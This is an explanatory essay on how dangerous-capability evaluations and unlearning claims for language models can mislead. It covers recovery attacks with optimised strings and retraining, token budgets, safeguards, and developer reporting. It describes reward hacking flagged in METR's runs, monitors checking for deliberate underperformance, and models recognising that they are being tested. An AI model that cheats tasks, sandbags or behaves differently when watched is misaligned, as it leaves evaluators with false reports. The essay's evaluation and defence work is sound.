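The second figure is too high. A guesser gets a quarter of the answers right without any information, so it is enough to store the answers to 40% of the questions and guess the rest: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55. For 1,273 questions that takes about 1,020 bits. A code that allows errors anywhere can do better still. Information theory gives the minimum number of bits per question when a share D of the answers may be wrong:

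R(D) = 2 − H(D) − D log₂ 3

where H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D). With D = 0.45, R is 0.294, which comes to about 375 bits for the whole test. The string therefore has about four times as much room as it would need, and the corrected estimate makes injection look easier than Feng and colleagues thought.

But a string with room for the answers need not contain them. The search used six questions, whose answers come to 12 bits. If the researchers had also tried 1,000 strings on the full test and kept the best, that choice would have added at most 10 bits. The original model's weights hold many of the other answers, but the search used that model for comparison only on the six questions, so nothing in the search favoured a string that carried answers to the rest. The unlearned model would also have had to find the right answer to each question in a string that it had never learned to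 decode.

The string could encode a general strategy much more easily than a thousand separate answers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. A string that pushed the model towards long options could account for 16 of the 24 points it gained, without containing any facts about biology. Nobody has shown that the string worked this way, but the possibility is a stronger objection than the bit count.

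Feng and colleagues also tried to demonstrate injection directly. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on the WMDP biology test until it had nearly memorised it, then used this version and seven of the questions to find a string. When they gave the string to the ordinary Llama 3.2 1B, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 177 more correct answers. Because the search used only seven questions, better test-taking explains the rise at least as well as injected answers do. Repeating the experiment with a model that had memorised wrong answers would help to separate the two explanations. Either way, the result weakens the case for hidden knowledge in the RMU model, because a string raised the score by about 14 points in a model that had never gone through unlearning.

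The result also depended on how answers were scored. When Feng and colleagues repeated the attack on the RMU model, it scored 53.9% by letter probability but only 26.3% when it wrote the answer in its own words, little better than without the string. They conclude that the string may mainly improve multiple-choice scores. Another explanation is that the model recovered the ability to recognise answers but still could not write them. Łucki and colleagues had noticed that their best strings did not always restore normal conversation, and when one did, the model's answers were often wrong and overconfident. Testing written answers alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

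### Retraining on other text

Feng and colleagues say the five texts that raised the RMU model to 62.4% came from the retain set, but Łucki and colleagues say they came from the forget set. If they came from the forget set, they may have contained a few of the answers, because that set includes papers that the question writers used.

Łucki and colleagues also tried ten texts from the retain set, which covers general biology but not the hazardous topics. The RMU model then scored 61.6%. For comparison, they had trained another copy of Zephyr to refuse the hazardous questions, which usually leaves knowledge in place. Ten texts raised that copy's score from 27.9% to 57.0%, so the RMU model recovered at least as readily as a model that had only learned to refuse.

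Doshi and Stickland used general web text, which is even further from the subject. After 1,000 training steps, their LLMU version of Zephyr scored 64.7% on biology, compared with 64.6% before unlearning, and in most of their experiments 100 steps were enough. LLMU had raised this model's perplexity on ordinary web text from 7.9 to about two billion, so it could no longer predict normal English. Web text mentions some biology, but 100 steps of it could hardly have taught the model a whole subject. It is much more likely that the training repaired the model's handling of text and that the biology had been there throughout.

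Retraining text that seems unrelated to the forgotten text may still share its sentence structure, and that similarity can help bring the answers back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares retraining on sentences built like those in the forgotten text with retraining on questions built like those in the test. The sentences restored the forgotten information almost completely after about 24 steps, while the questions had a much weaker effect. If retraining only taught models the test format, the questions should have worked better.

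Feng and colleagues' main evidence against step 2 comes from Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, which therefore could not have learned about TOFU's 200 invented authors beforehand. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each author and fine-tuned the model on 100, 200 or 500 of the 2,000 questions. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, even though it had no earlier knowledge of the authors to recover.

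The model may have picked up the format, or some pattern in how the correct options were worded. It may also have learned about the same authors it was later tested on. Feng and colleagues treat the questions as about different people, but they do not describe keeping all ten questions about an author in the same set. If they picked 500 questions at random, about 94% of the authors would have had at least one question in the training set, and knowing an author's country or genre helps with other questions about that author. The experiment does not show which of these happened, so a rise after retraining is not, by itself, proof of earlier knowledge.

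A mismatch in format can also hide knowledge the model still has. Feng and colleagues found that models generally recovered after fewer examples when the retraining material had the same format as the material used for unlearning. They recommend testing the model in several answer formats, and limiting and reporting how much information an attack could supply.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

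In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) studied unlearned models with the same approach as Zheng and colleagues' recovery test. They retrained a model on some facts and tested it on others that cannot be guessed from them.

They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, and the model had learned that, the weights after successful unlearning should look no different. In symbols, with Y for the correct answer, θ for the weights before unlearning and U for the unlearning process,

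I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, the amount that the unlearned weights reveal about the answer. Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model. Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining the model on 628 of the facts that it was supposed to forget and testing it on another 157.

They used three collections of facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They were strict about overlap, and of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions only 785 remained. They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, a form of gradient ascent, and training on wrong answers. Each method worked on plain sentences, and the retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. Deeb and Roger measured the result as

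recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For all three methods and all three collections, the recovery rate was at least 88% when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. Dividing by the retrained original's accuracy is a sensible precaution, because practising the format should help both models. But the formula makes poor results look better than they are, because it counts correct guesses as recovered knowledge. If the original scored 70%, a model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 36%. Correcting for guessing in that case lowers 88% to about 81%, which is still most of the knowledge.

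Even severe damage to a model did not necessarily destroy the facts it had learned. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining still restored a high score on questions about the years of events. Before the retraining, many testers would have assumed that the model had lost this knowledge.

The results were different for facts that the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned it on the birth years of invented people and then tried to remove that information. After RMU, most of the birth years came back, but after the other two methods the recovery rate was below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to remove. Tests with invented facts could therefore make an unlearning method look better than it would be at removing a real model's knowledge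 of biology.

Because the birth years were invented, Deeb and Roger could also give the same retraining to a model that had never seen any of these people. Its best score was 31.2%. Chance is 25%, and on 157 questions the best of many runs could easily reach 31% by luck. So the retraining taught almost nothing about the tested people, and the high recovery after RMU must have come from information still in the weights. The two low recovery rates are close to the untaught model's score, assuming the original model knew nearly all the birth years.

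Small flaws in the data can change such a result. In an earlier version of the experiment, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining recovered the information after all three methods. After Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates, most of the information no longer came back after two of the methods. The reason for the change is unclear, because a second, conflicting birth year would not directly teach a model the right one.

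Experiments on models trained to withhold something they demonstrably know suggest that brief training can recover much of it. Deeb and Roger taught a model to hide certain birth years, and retraining it on some of them raised its score on others from 35% to 83%.

### The same help for a model that never learned the subject

For real knowledge, the natural comparison is a model that was never trained on the subject, but almost every large model has been trained on a great deal of biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained their own 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on an unfiltered collection of text and others on versions from which filters had removed documents flagged as related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents.

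Even without this material, the filtered models scored well above 25% on the WMDP biology questions. To find out why, O'Brien and colleagues showed three other models only the answer options. These models scored between 50% and 55% without seeing the questions, and all three were right on 405 of them. The table separates those 405 from the other 868:

| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | Other 868 questions |
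|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stricter filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

Chance is therefore the wrong baseline for a recovery test. An unlearned model of this kind that rose from 25% to 40% would only match the score of a model that had never read the hazardous material. Under answer-text scoring, however, the filtered models did no better than guessing.

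A tester can use such a model to correct for whatever the help itself adds:

recovered knowledge ≈ (U₂ − U₁) − (N₂ − N₁)

U₁ and U₂ are the unlearned model's scores before and after the help, and N₁ and N₂ are the scores of the model that never learned the subject. O'Brien and colleagues made this kind of comparison, with practice in the test format as the help. They trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents from other subjects. On the 868 harder questions, the unfiltered model gained 2.07 points and the filtered one 1.96. Both gains were small and nearly equal, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain the filtered model's lower score.

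Fine-tuning on unrelated text affected suppressed and missing knowledge very differently. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, which, like RMU, disrupts the activations on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, and the biology score rose again. The same fine-tuning left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Since the articles did not teach the filtered models the answers, they are unlikely to have taught the circuit-broken model either. This is the best available support for step 2 when the text is unrelated.

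A model can learn a subject from text about it, but slowly. The researchers trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens from the WMDP forget set, in up to 10,000 steps. The models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models that had gone through circuit breaking or similar training. If that much text teaches a model slowly, five texts from the same collection cannot have taught Łucki and colleagues' model hundreds of answers.

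The comparison is imperfect because the filtered models also missed a good deal of ordinary biology. A model that has lost only the hazardous facts still has the background that makes them easier to learn, so it might relearn them faster than a filtered model could learn them for the first time. An ideal control would differ from the unlearned model only in never having learned the hazardous facts.

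Experiments on the filtered models also confirm that a multiple-choice score can rise without the knowledge it is supposed to measure. O'Brien and colleagues adjusted the models' activations to make them answer 32 practice questions correctly. This worked surprisingly well on other multiple-choice questions but failed under answer-text scoring. They suspect the adjustment taught the models general tricks for choosing between options. Training filtered models on documents full of deliberately false biology also often raised the scores. The researchers think these documents made the models familiar enough with biological terms to use the same kind of trick.

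Solved examples from the same subject also need this control. With 16 solved WMDP questions in the prompt, the filtered models scored higher than the models that had learned the subject and then gone through circuit breaking. A tester who relied on few-shot prompting alone could easily mistake the filtered models for the ones with hidden knowledge.

### When the answers do not come back

Some unlearning methods withstand this kind of test. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), JensUn++ removed facts from Llama 3.2 3B, and further training on the material the model was supposed to keep did not bring them back. This is a fairly weak test, and training on some of the forgotten facts and testing on the others would be more demanding.

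Even Deeb and Roger's method can miss surviving knowledge. They point out that each fact might be hidden in a different part of the network, so retraining on some facts would not bring back the others. The outcome also depends on how hard the tester tries. Deeb and Roger overcame RepNoise, a defence meant to make retraining difficult, by trying a wider range of training settings.

Comparing two unlearning methods by how much retraining raises the score can also mislead. Suppose retraining takes one model from 25% to 50% and another from 40% to 50%. The first rise is larger, but both models end up with the same amount of usable knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares versions with nearly the same score before retraining, and measures what came back by their score on held-out questions afterwards.

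A model may also be too damaged to recover, like some in Ataee and Triantafillou's tests. One way to check is to put the answer in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well because they could still use the abstracts, even though they lacked the facts. The models that had gone through circuit breaking often failed even with the abstracts, so their failure on the ordinary test is poor evidence that they don't know the answers.

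## From a low score to the claim that a dangerous capability is absent

Before releasing a powerful model, a developer usually tests it for dangerous capabilities and publishes the results in a system card, also called a model report. A developer that considers the model too weak to be dangerous relies on an argument like this:

1. The model scored below a threshold.
2. Any model that could give dangerous help would score above the threshold if it did its best.
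3. The test drew out the best that this model can do.
4. No likely user could draw out more.
5. So the model lacks the dangerous capability.

The score itself supports only the first premise. Each kind of output failure is a reason to doubt at least one of the others, or even the score:

| Why the score was low | What goes wrong in the argument |
|---|---|
| The software lost correct answers | The model's real score may be above the threshold |
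| The model's output was broken | The test did not draw out its best, and someone with the weights might repair it |
| The model refused | The test measured a safeguard, which a user might get around |
| The model ran out of tokens or attempts | A user with more money or patience could draw out more |
| The model deliberately underperformed | It might do better in real use than in the test |
| The task was impossible as set | Even a dangerous model would have failed it |

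A developer who claims to have removed knowledge from a model uses the same argument, which fails for the same reasons. For example, if unlearning left the output broken, the test did not draw out what the model still knows. The removal claim also needs stronger evidence, because the model certainly had the knowledge once.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability. Let s be the chance that a model with the capability scores below the threshold anyway, and r the chance that a model without it does. Then

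P(capable | low score) = sπ / (sπ + r(1 − π))

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has the capability before it is tested (π), and that a model without it scores low 95% of the time (r). If the test is good and a capable model scores low only 5% of the time (s), a low score reduces the probability that the model is capable to 1.3%. If refusals and lost answers raise s to 40%, the probability is 9.5%. Now suppose the model has gone through unlearning, and earlier results with the method suggest a 60% chance that the knowledge survived, so π is 60%. With s still at 40%, the probability after a low score is 39%.

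### Reading the failed attempts

The most direct way to estimate s is to find out why attempts failed. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives software bugs and weak elicitation as two reasons the share of tasks solved can be misleading. Tests of agents, models that use tools over many steps, are especially prone to bugs because they depend on a lot of other software.

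METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, examined failures in this way when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It was assessing two dangers: that AI could speed up AI research more than tenfold, and that an AI system could acquire resources and keep itself running without human control. Its main measure was the time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it. METR had the model attempt 170 tasks, mostly in software, and fitted a curve of this form:

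P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Its staff then read many of the failed runs of an earlier version of the model. Some failures seemed genuine. Others were spurious because the task had ambiguous instructions or depended on a tool the agent lacked. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.

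This did not change METR's conclusion that the risk was low. METR considered even a 20-hour time horizon too short for either danger, and its worst-case forecast for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. Raising that forecast by the same 28% would give about 17 hours, still under 20. The claim that a capability is absent can still hold when some tasks are faulty, if the model is far enough below the threshold.

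METR calls this correction highly biased because its staff looked for faults only in failed runs. Suppose a model succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts, and a reviewer finds that ten of the failures came from faulty tasks. Leaving those out raises the success rate from 40% to 44%. But if the reviewer also checked the successes and left out six that should not count, the rate would be 34 out of 84, or about 40% again.

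METR checked for one kind of false success, reward hacking, in which a model cheats to make an attempt appear successful. A monitor based on GPT-5 flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of them. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes, which was a bigger change than leaving out the seven tasks made. If METR had counted the cheating as success and left out the faulty tasks, the estimate would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes.

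Reading the records can also reveal deliberate underperformance, but less reliably. METR looked at 81 records that included the model's reasoning. A monitor flagged seven for signs of deliberate underperformance, but human reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. The monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. METR found no evidence that the model was holding back, but considered this finding weak because the model could probably tell it was being tested.

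### How long the model may keep trying

A model can fail a perfectly good task because the test stops too soon. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much difference this makes. The researchers, all at AISI, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual on five tests. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and when a record became too long, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. The budgets in this table include everything the model reads and writes:

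| Test | Usual budget | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
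| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two tests varied widely, and the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems. Even so, a tester who stopped at the usual budget would have missed considerable capability on those two tests and almost none on the last two.

One long run can show how the model would have scored at every smaller budget. For each attempt i, the researchers recorded its final credited score s(i) and the number of tokens κ(i) at which the model first reached it. The average score at a budget of t tokens is then

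S(t) = (1/N) × (sum of s(i) over all attempts with κ(i) ≤ t)

where N is the number of attempts. This saves money, but it may understate what a model would do with a budget that really was smaller. METR's software reminds a model to submit its work when its tokens are about to run out, and the scores of some models jumped at that point. A run that the tester cuts short only on paper gets no such reminder.

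To judge whether a score has stopped rising, McFadyen and colleagues measured its growth near the token limit:

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

Here g is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in tokens would add if growth continued at the same rate. A model that scored 40% with 5 million tokens and 43% with 10 million would have g = 3/0.301, or about 10. The researchers treated a g below 1 as weak growth.

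The most worrying result for claims of absence comes from cybersecurity. AISI had already run ten models on 71 tasks that require breaking into a system and finding a hidden piece of text. With a limit of 50 million tokens, g was still above 1 for all ten, so none of those scores is the most the model can achieve. More tokens do not always help in security work, though. *Beyond Success Rate (2026)* reports that success rises with spending on Cybench, another test of breaking into systems. But on BOTS v1, a test of investigating attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some of its competitors.

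A fixed budget can also hide progress between one model and the next. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the AISI study stopped improving early, while newer ones generally kept improving. A developer that tests each new model with last year's budget may therefore underestimate it more than the old one.

But a generous test can give a model help that a user could not. In half of the runs, the model received feedback on whether each submitted answer was correct. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. Someone writing a program can often get such feedback by running it, but someone asking an expert question usually can't, because they would already need to know the answer.

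Even when the models received no feedback, the researchers gave credit if any of the submitted answers was right. Marking only the first or the last answer lowered the scores on most tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a correct answer with a worse one, so a user who saw only the final answer would not have benefited from the correct one.

### Trying hard without fooling oneself

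More tokens are only one way to draw out a capability. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes others, such as better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several responses, and having copies of a model criticise each other. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have.

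The protocol is a checklist for trying these techniques in a controlled way. Testers begin with a baseline, to measure what each change adds, and run a small pilot study before the main experiment. They look for glaring failures and fix them, check that the tools work, and keep trying prompt techniques until they run out of ones that could help. They report the changes that helped and the ones that didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat the ones that failed. They guard against data leakage, where information from the test questions influences the method under test.

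Leakage matters because a tester who tries enough prompts will find one that does well by luck. Suppose a model guesses on 100 four-option questions. Its score with any one prompt will be around 25%, give or take about 4 points. If the tester tries 20 prompts and the guesses are independent, the best score will average about 33%. The problem is much smaller on a long test. With 1,273 questions, the number in the WMDP biology test, the best of 20 scores would average about 27%.

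The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. A good prompt will keep most of its advantage on the second set, unlike one that was merely lucky. This also matches what a malicious user needs, a prompt that works on questions whose answers they don't know. The same precaution applies to solved examples and optimised strings, although they can also raise a score by giving the model information it lacked.

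Giving the model several attempts and counting any success raises a similar problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Counting at least one success in ten is a sensible measure for a task like breaking into a computer, where the attacker knows when an attempt has worked. It is useless for a four-option question, because someone guessing at random would have about a 94% chance of getting at least one of ten tries right.

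### What companies report

Developers' reports have often left out the information readers need to check these premises. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint is about the threshold for dangerous capability. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of the four biology tests he discusses, and OpenAI noted that it scored close to the maximum on the fourth. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats, but did not explain how it concluded that o3 was still below that level. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison, and did not say what result would have changed its conclusion.

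He also argues that the companies underestimate their models because of poor elicitation. His examples, which he says he chose selectively, include these:

- Other researchers repeated Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%.
- Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. METR had measured 0.51 for the same model.
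- Google DeepMind changed its score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by letting the model make several attempts.

These gaps are large enough to change a conclusion, but they do not show that any of the models was dangerous. Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model did not have dangerous cyber capabilities, but he objects that Meta's tests could not have ruled them out. Anthropic had said that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

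One reader defended high thresholds in a reply to his post. The reader argued that most tests do not require a model to remember things over a long period or to keep learning, so a model can beat experts on a test and still be of little use in a real project. If that is right, a company can reasonably set a threshold above the experts' score, but it still needs to give readers this reason.

By autumn 2026, some companies had stopped claiming that their best models lacked certain capabilities. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical capabilities and "Critical", a higher level, for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for High and Critical biological capabilities. In biology, then, OpenAI now claims only that the models lack Critical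 capabilities, and it has to rely on safeguards for the dangers below that level.

Anthropic made a similar judgment in November 2026, when it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biology.

### When the score includes the safeguards

Safeguards make a published score harder to interpret, because the score may reflect the product rather than the underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable, which anyone can use, has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. A low Fable score on a biology test may therefore be good evidence of what the public can get from the model but poor evidence of what someone who stole the weights could get.

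Safeguards can lower scores even on harmless tasks. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench than Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights. Cyber safeguards caused the gap by interfering with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Earlier that year, users had complained that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. An outside test found that its weights had not changed, but that a filter was passing the hardest tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8, so tests of Fable 5 partly measured the older model's ability.

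The clearest way to separate refusal from inability is to test the same model with and without its safeguards. OpenAI let SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, do this with several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the results. In one variant, OpenAI had turned off the biology filters around the model, but the model itself could still refuse. Another, called "railfree", had neither the filters nor the model's own biology safeguards.

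One test asked the model to get around the screening that companies use to catch orders for dangerous DNA. With the filters off, an updated variant refused every request. The railfree variant scored 69.8%. An evaluator who had only the updated variant and counted refusals as failures would have recorded a zero for a model that could do most of the test.

An earlier variant with the filters off refused only 2.1% of the requests. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and continued helping. SecureBio warns that a user could apply this help to the dangerous sequence. A record that lists responses only as "refused" or "complied" has no category for this kind of response.

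SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its knowledge scores, which can make the scores misleading if a model refuses harder questions more often. But on SecureBio's main virology test, four variants with different safeguards all scored between about 59% and 62%, compared with 21.6% for experts, so leaving out refusals probably had little effect. SecureBio also points out that its scores do not measure how much help a user would get from the product with its safeguards on.

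Developers have begun to report on deliberate underperformance too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on it in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and separate sections on elicitation. A model can underperform on purpose only if it recognises a test, and such recognition is becoming more common. In Anthropic's behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice or action in 43% of the records, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little idea of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The audits tested how the model behaves, so the 43% does not show that it held back on tests of dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026)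 lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

### What a report should contain

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and other organisations. The standard assesses how well a company reports its tests, so a company can meet it with a poor test if it describes the test properly.

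Several of its requirements correspond directly to the argument from a low score:

| What the reader needs to check | What STREAM asks the developer to report |
|---|---|
| Whether the score is right | How many questions there were, how the developer marked them, and whether anyone compared an automatic grader with people or other graders |
| Whether the threshold makes sense | Which threat the test concerns, which results would rule the capability in or out, and how humans scored |
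| Whether the test drew out the model's best | The exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation techniques, and results under other conditions |
| Whether the conclusion could have been different | What evidence would have proved it wrong, and whether the developer wrote this down in advance |

Writing down the conditions in advance stops a company from raising the threshold after its model has passed it. STREAM also recommends reporting how much time the company allowed for interpreting the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements about the interpretation.

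The summary checklist has no separate item for the share of refused, cut-off or unreadable responses, so a developer could describe its safeguards and its grader correctly and still leave out that the model answered only half the questions.

Some details, such as example questions about weapons, could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give such details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body in the report. Readers then have to trust the body's judgment, but they no longer depend on the developer alone.

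### What outside evaluators can test

An outside evaluator can check a developer's claim only as far as its access allows. Each kind of access in this table makes further tests possible:

| Access | Tests it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The public product | Reword questions, repeat them and read the responses |
| An interface for programmers | Set the token limit, add solved examples and tools, and re-score stored responses |
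| Token probabilities | Compare the most probable option with the written answer |
| Visible reasoning | Look for signs of deliberate underperformance |
| A version without safeguards | Separate refusals from wrong answers |
| Fine-tuning | Retrain the model on some facts and test it on others |
| The weights | Train probes, change activations and attempt any kind of repair |

An evaluator can have some of these kinds of access without others. METR could see GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning but did not report having the weights, and SecureBio had a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. To check a claim about unlearning, an evaluator also needs the original model for comparison.

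Some causes of a low score are hard to find with any of these tests, so evaluators also depend on what the developer tells them. OpenAI assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. METR had also signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. METR made no changes to its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the arrangement as robust oversight.

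Evaluators also have limited time. METR first received a version of the model on 4 November 2025. On 11 November, OpenAI confirmed which version was final, and the next day it warned that a bug might have affected METR's results. METR ran its tests again and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. If nobody had noticed the bug, METR might have reported its effects as limits of the model. SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report, which it delivered four days before the public release.

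### False reassurance and false alarm

How strong the evidence of absence should be depends on what each mistake would cost. False reassurance means treating a dangerous model as safe. A false alarm means treating a safe model as dangerous. If p is the probability that the model has the capability, H the cost of false reassurance and D the cost of a false alarm, relying on the claim of absence has the lower expected cost when

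p < D / (D + H)

If false reassurance would be 50 times as harmful, p has to be below about 2%. In the earlier example, a low score on the good test left p at 1.3%, which meets that threshold, but the same score on the test with many refusals and lost answers left it at 9.5%. Nobody can estimate H precisely for a biological attack, but the example shows why a test that is good enough for choosing a chatbot can be inadequate for ruling out a dangerous capability.

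H also depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards when it finds a mistake. McCaslin and colleagues point out that releasing the weights is often irreversible, so a developer that plans to release them needs stronger evidence.

False alarms can also delay useful products and lead companies to add safeguards that interfere with harmless work, as they did on Terminal-Bench. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want reports to help governments avoid too much caution as well as too little.

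Models may already perform better in laboratory tests than they do for real users, which is the best argument against ever more intensive elicitation. Test tasks usually have clear instructions and a definite end, and the testers know how to get the most out of a model. METR, for example, gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt. It also found that agents generally do better on such tests than in messier real settings. Some agents could solve programming tasks that take people an hour but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. In a METR study from early 2025, experienced programmers gained little or nothing from AI tools, even on short tasks. METR therefore treats its test results as a rough upper limit on what a model can do in practice.

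That is reasonable for a model that has to act alone in the real world. It is less convincing for knowledge, because a person can take one correct answer from a model and do the rest themselves. Laboratory elicitation can also fall short of real use, because users will try many more set-ups than a small team can in two weeks. With Codex, OpenAI's software for running the model as a programming agent, METR estimated a time horizon of less than an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes using its own software. Had METR used only Codex, it would have badly underestimated the model.

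AISI matches the elicitation to the people who might misuse the model, who differ in prompting skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford. A beginner with a chatbot may never find the prompt that a specialist would use, and could not tell which of ten answers was right. A well-funded group could do both, and could also retrain the model if it had the weights. A test with ordinary prompts and the safeguards on could therefore support the claim that a beginner cannot get dangerous help from the product, but not the same claim about a well-funded group.
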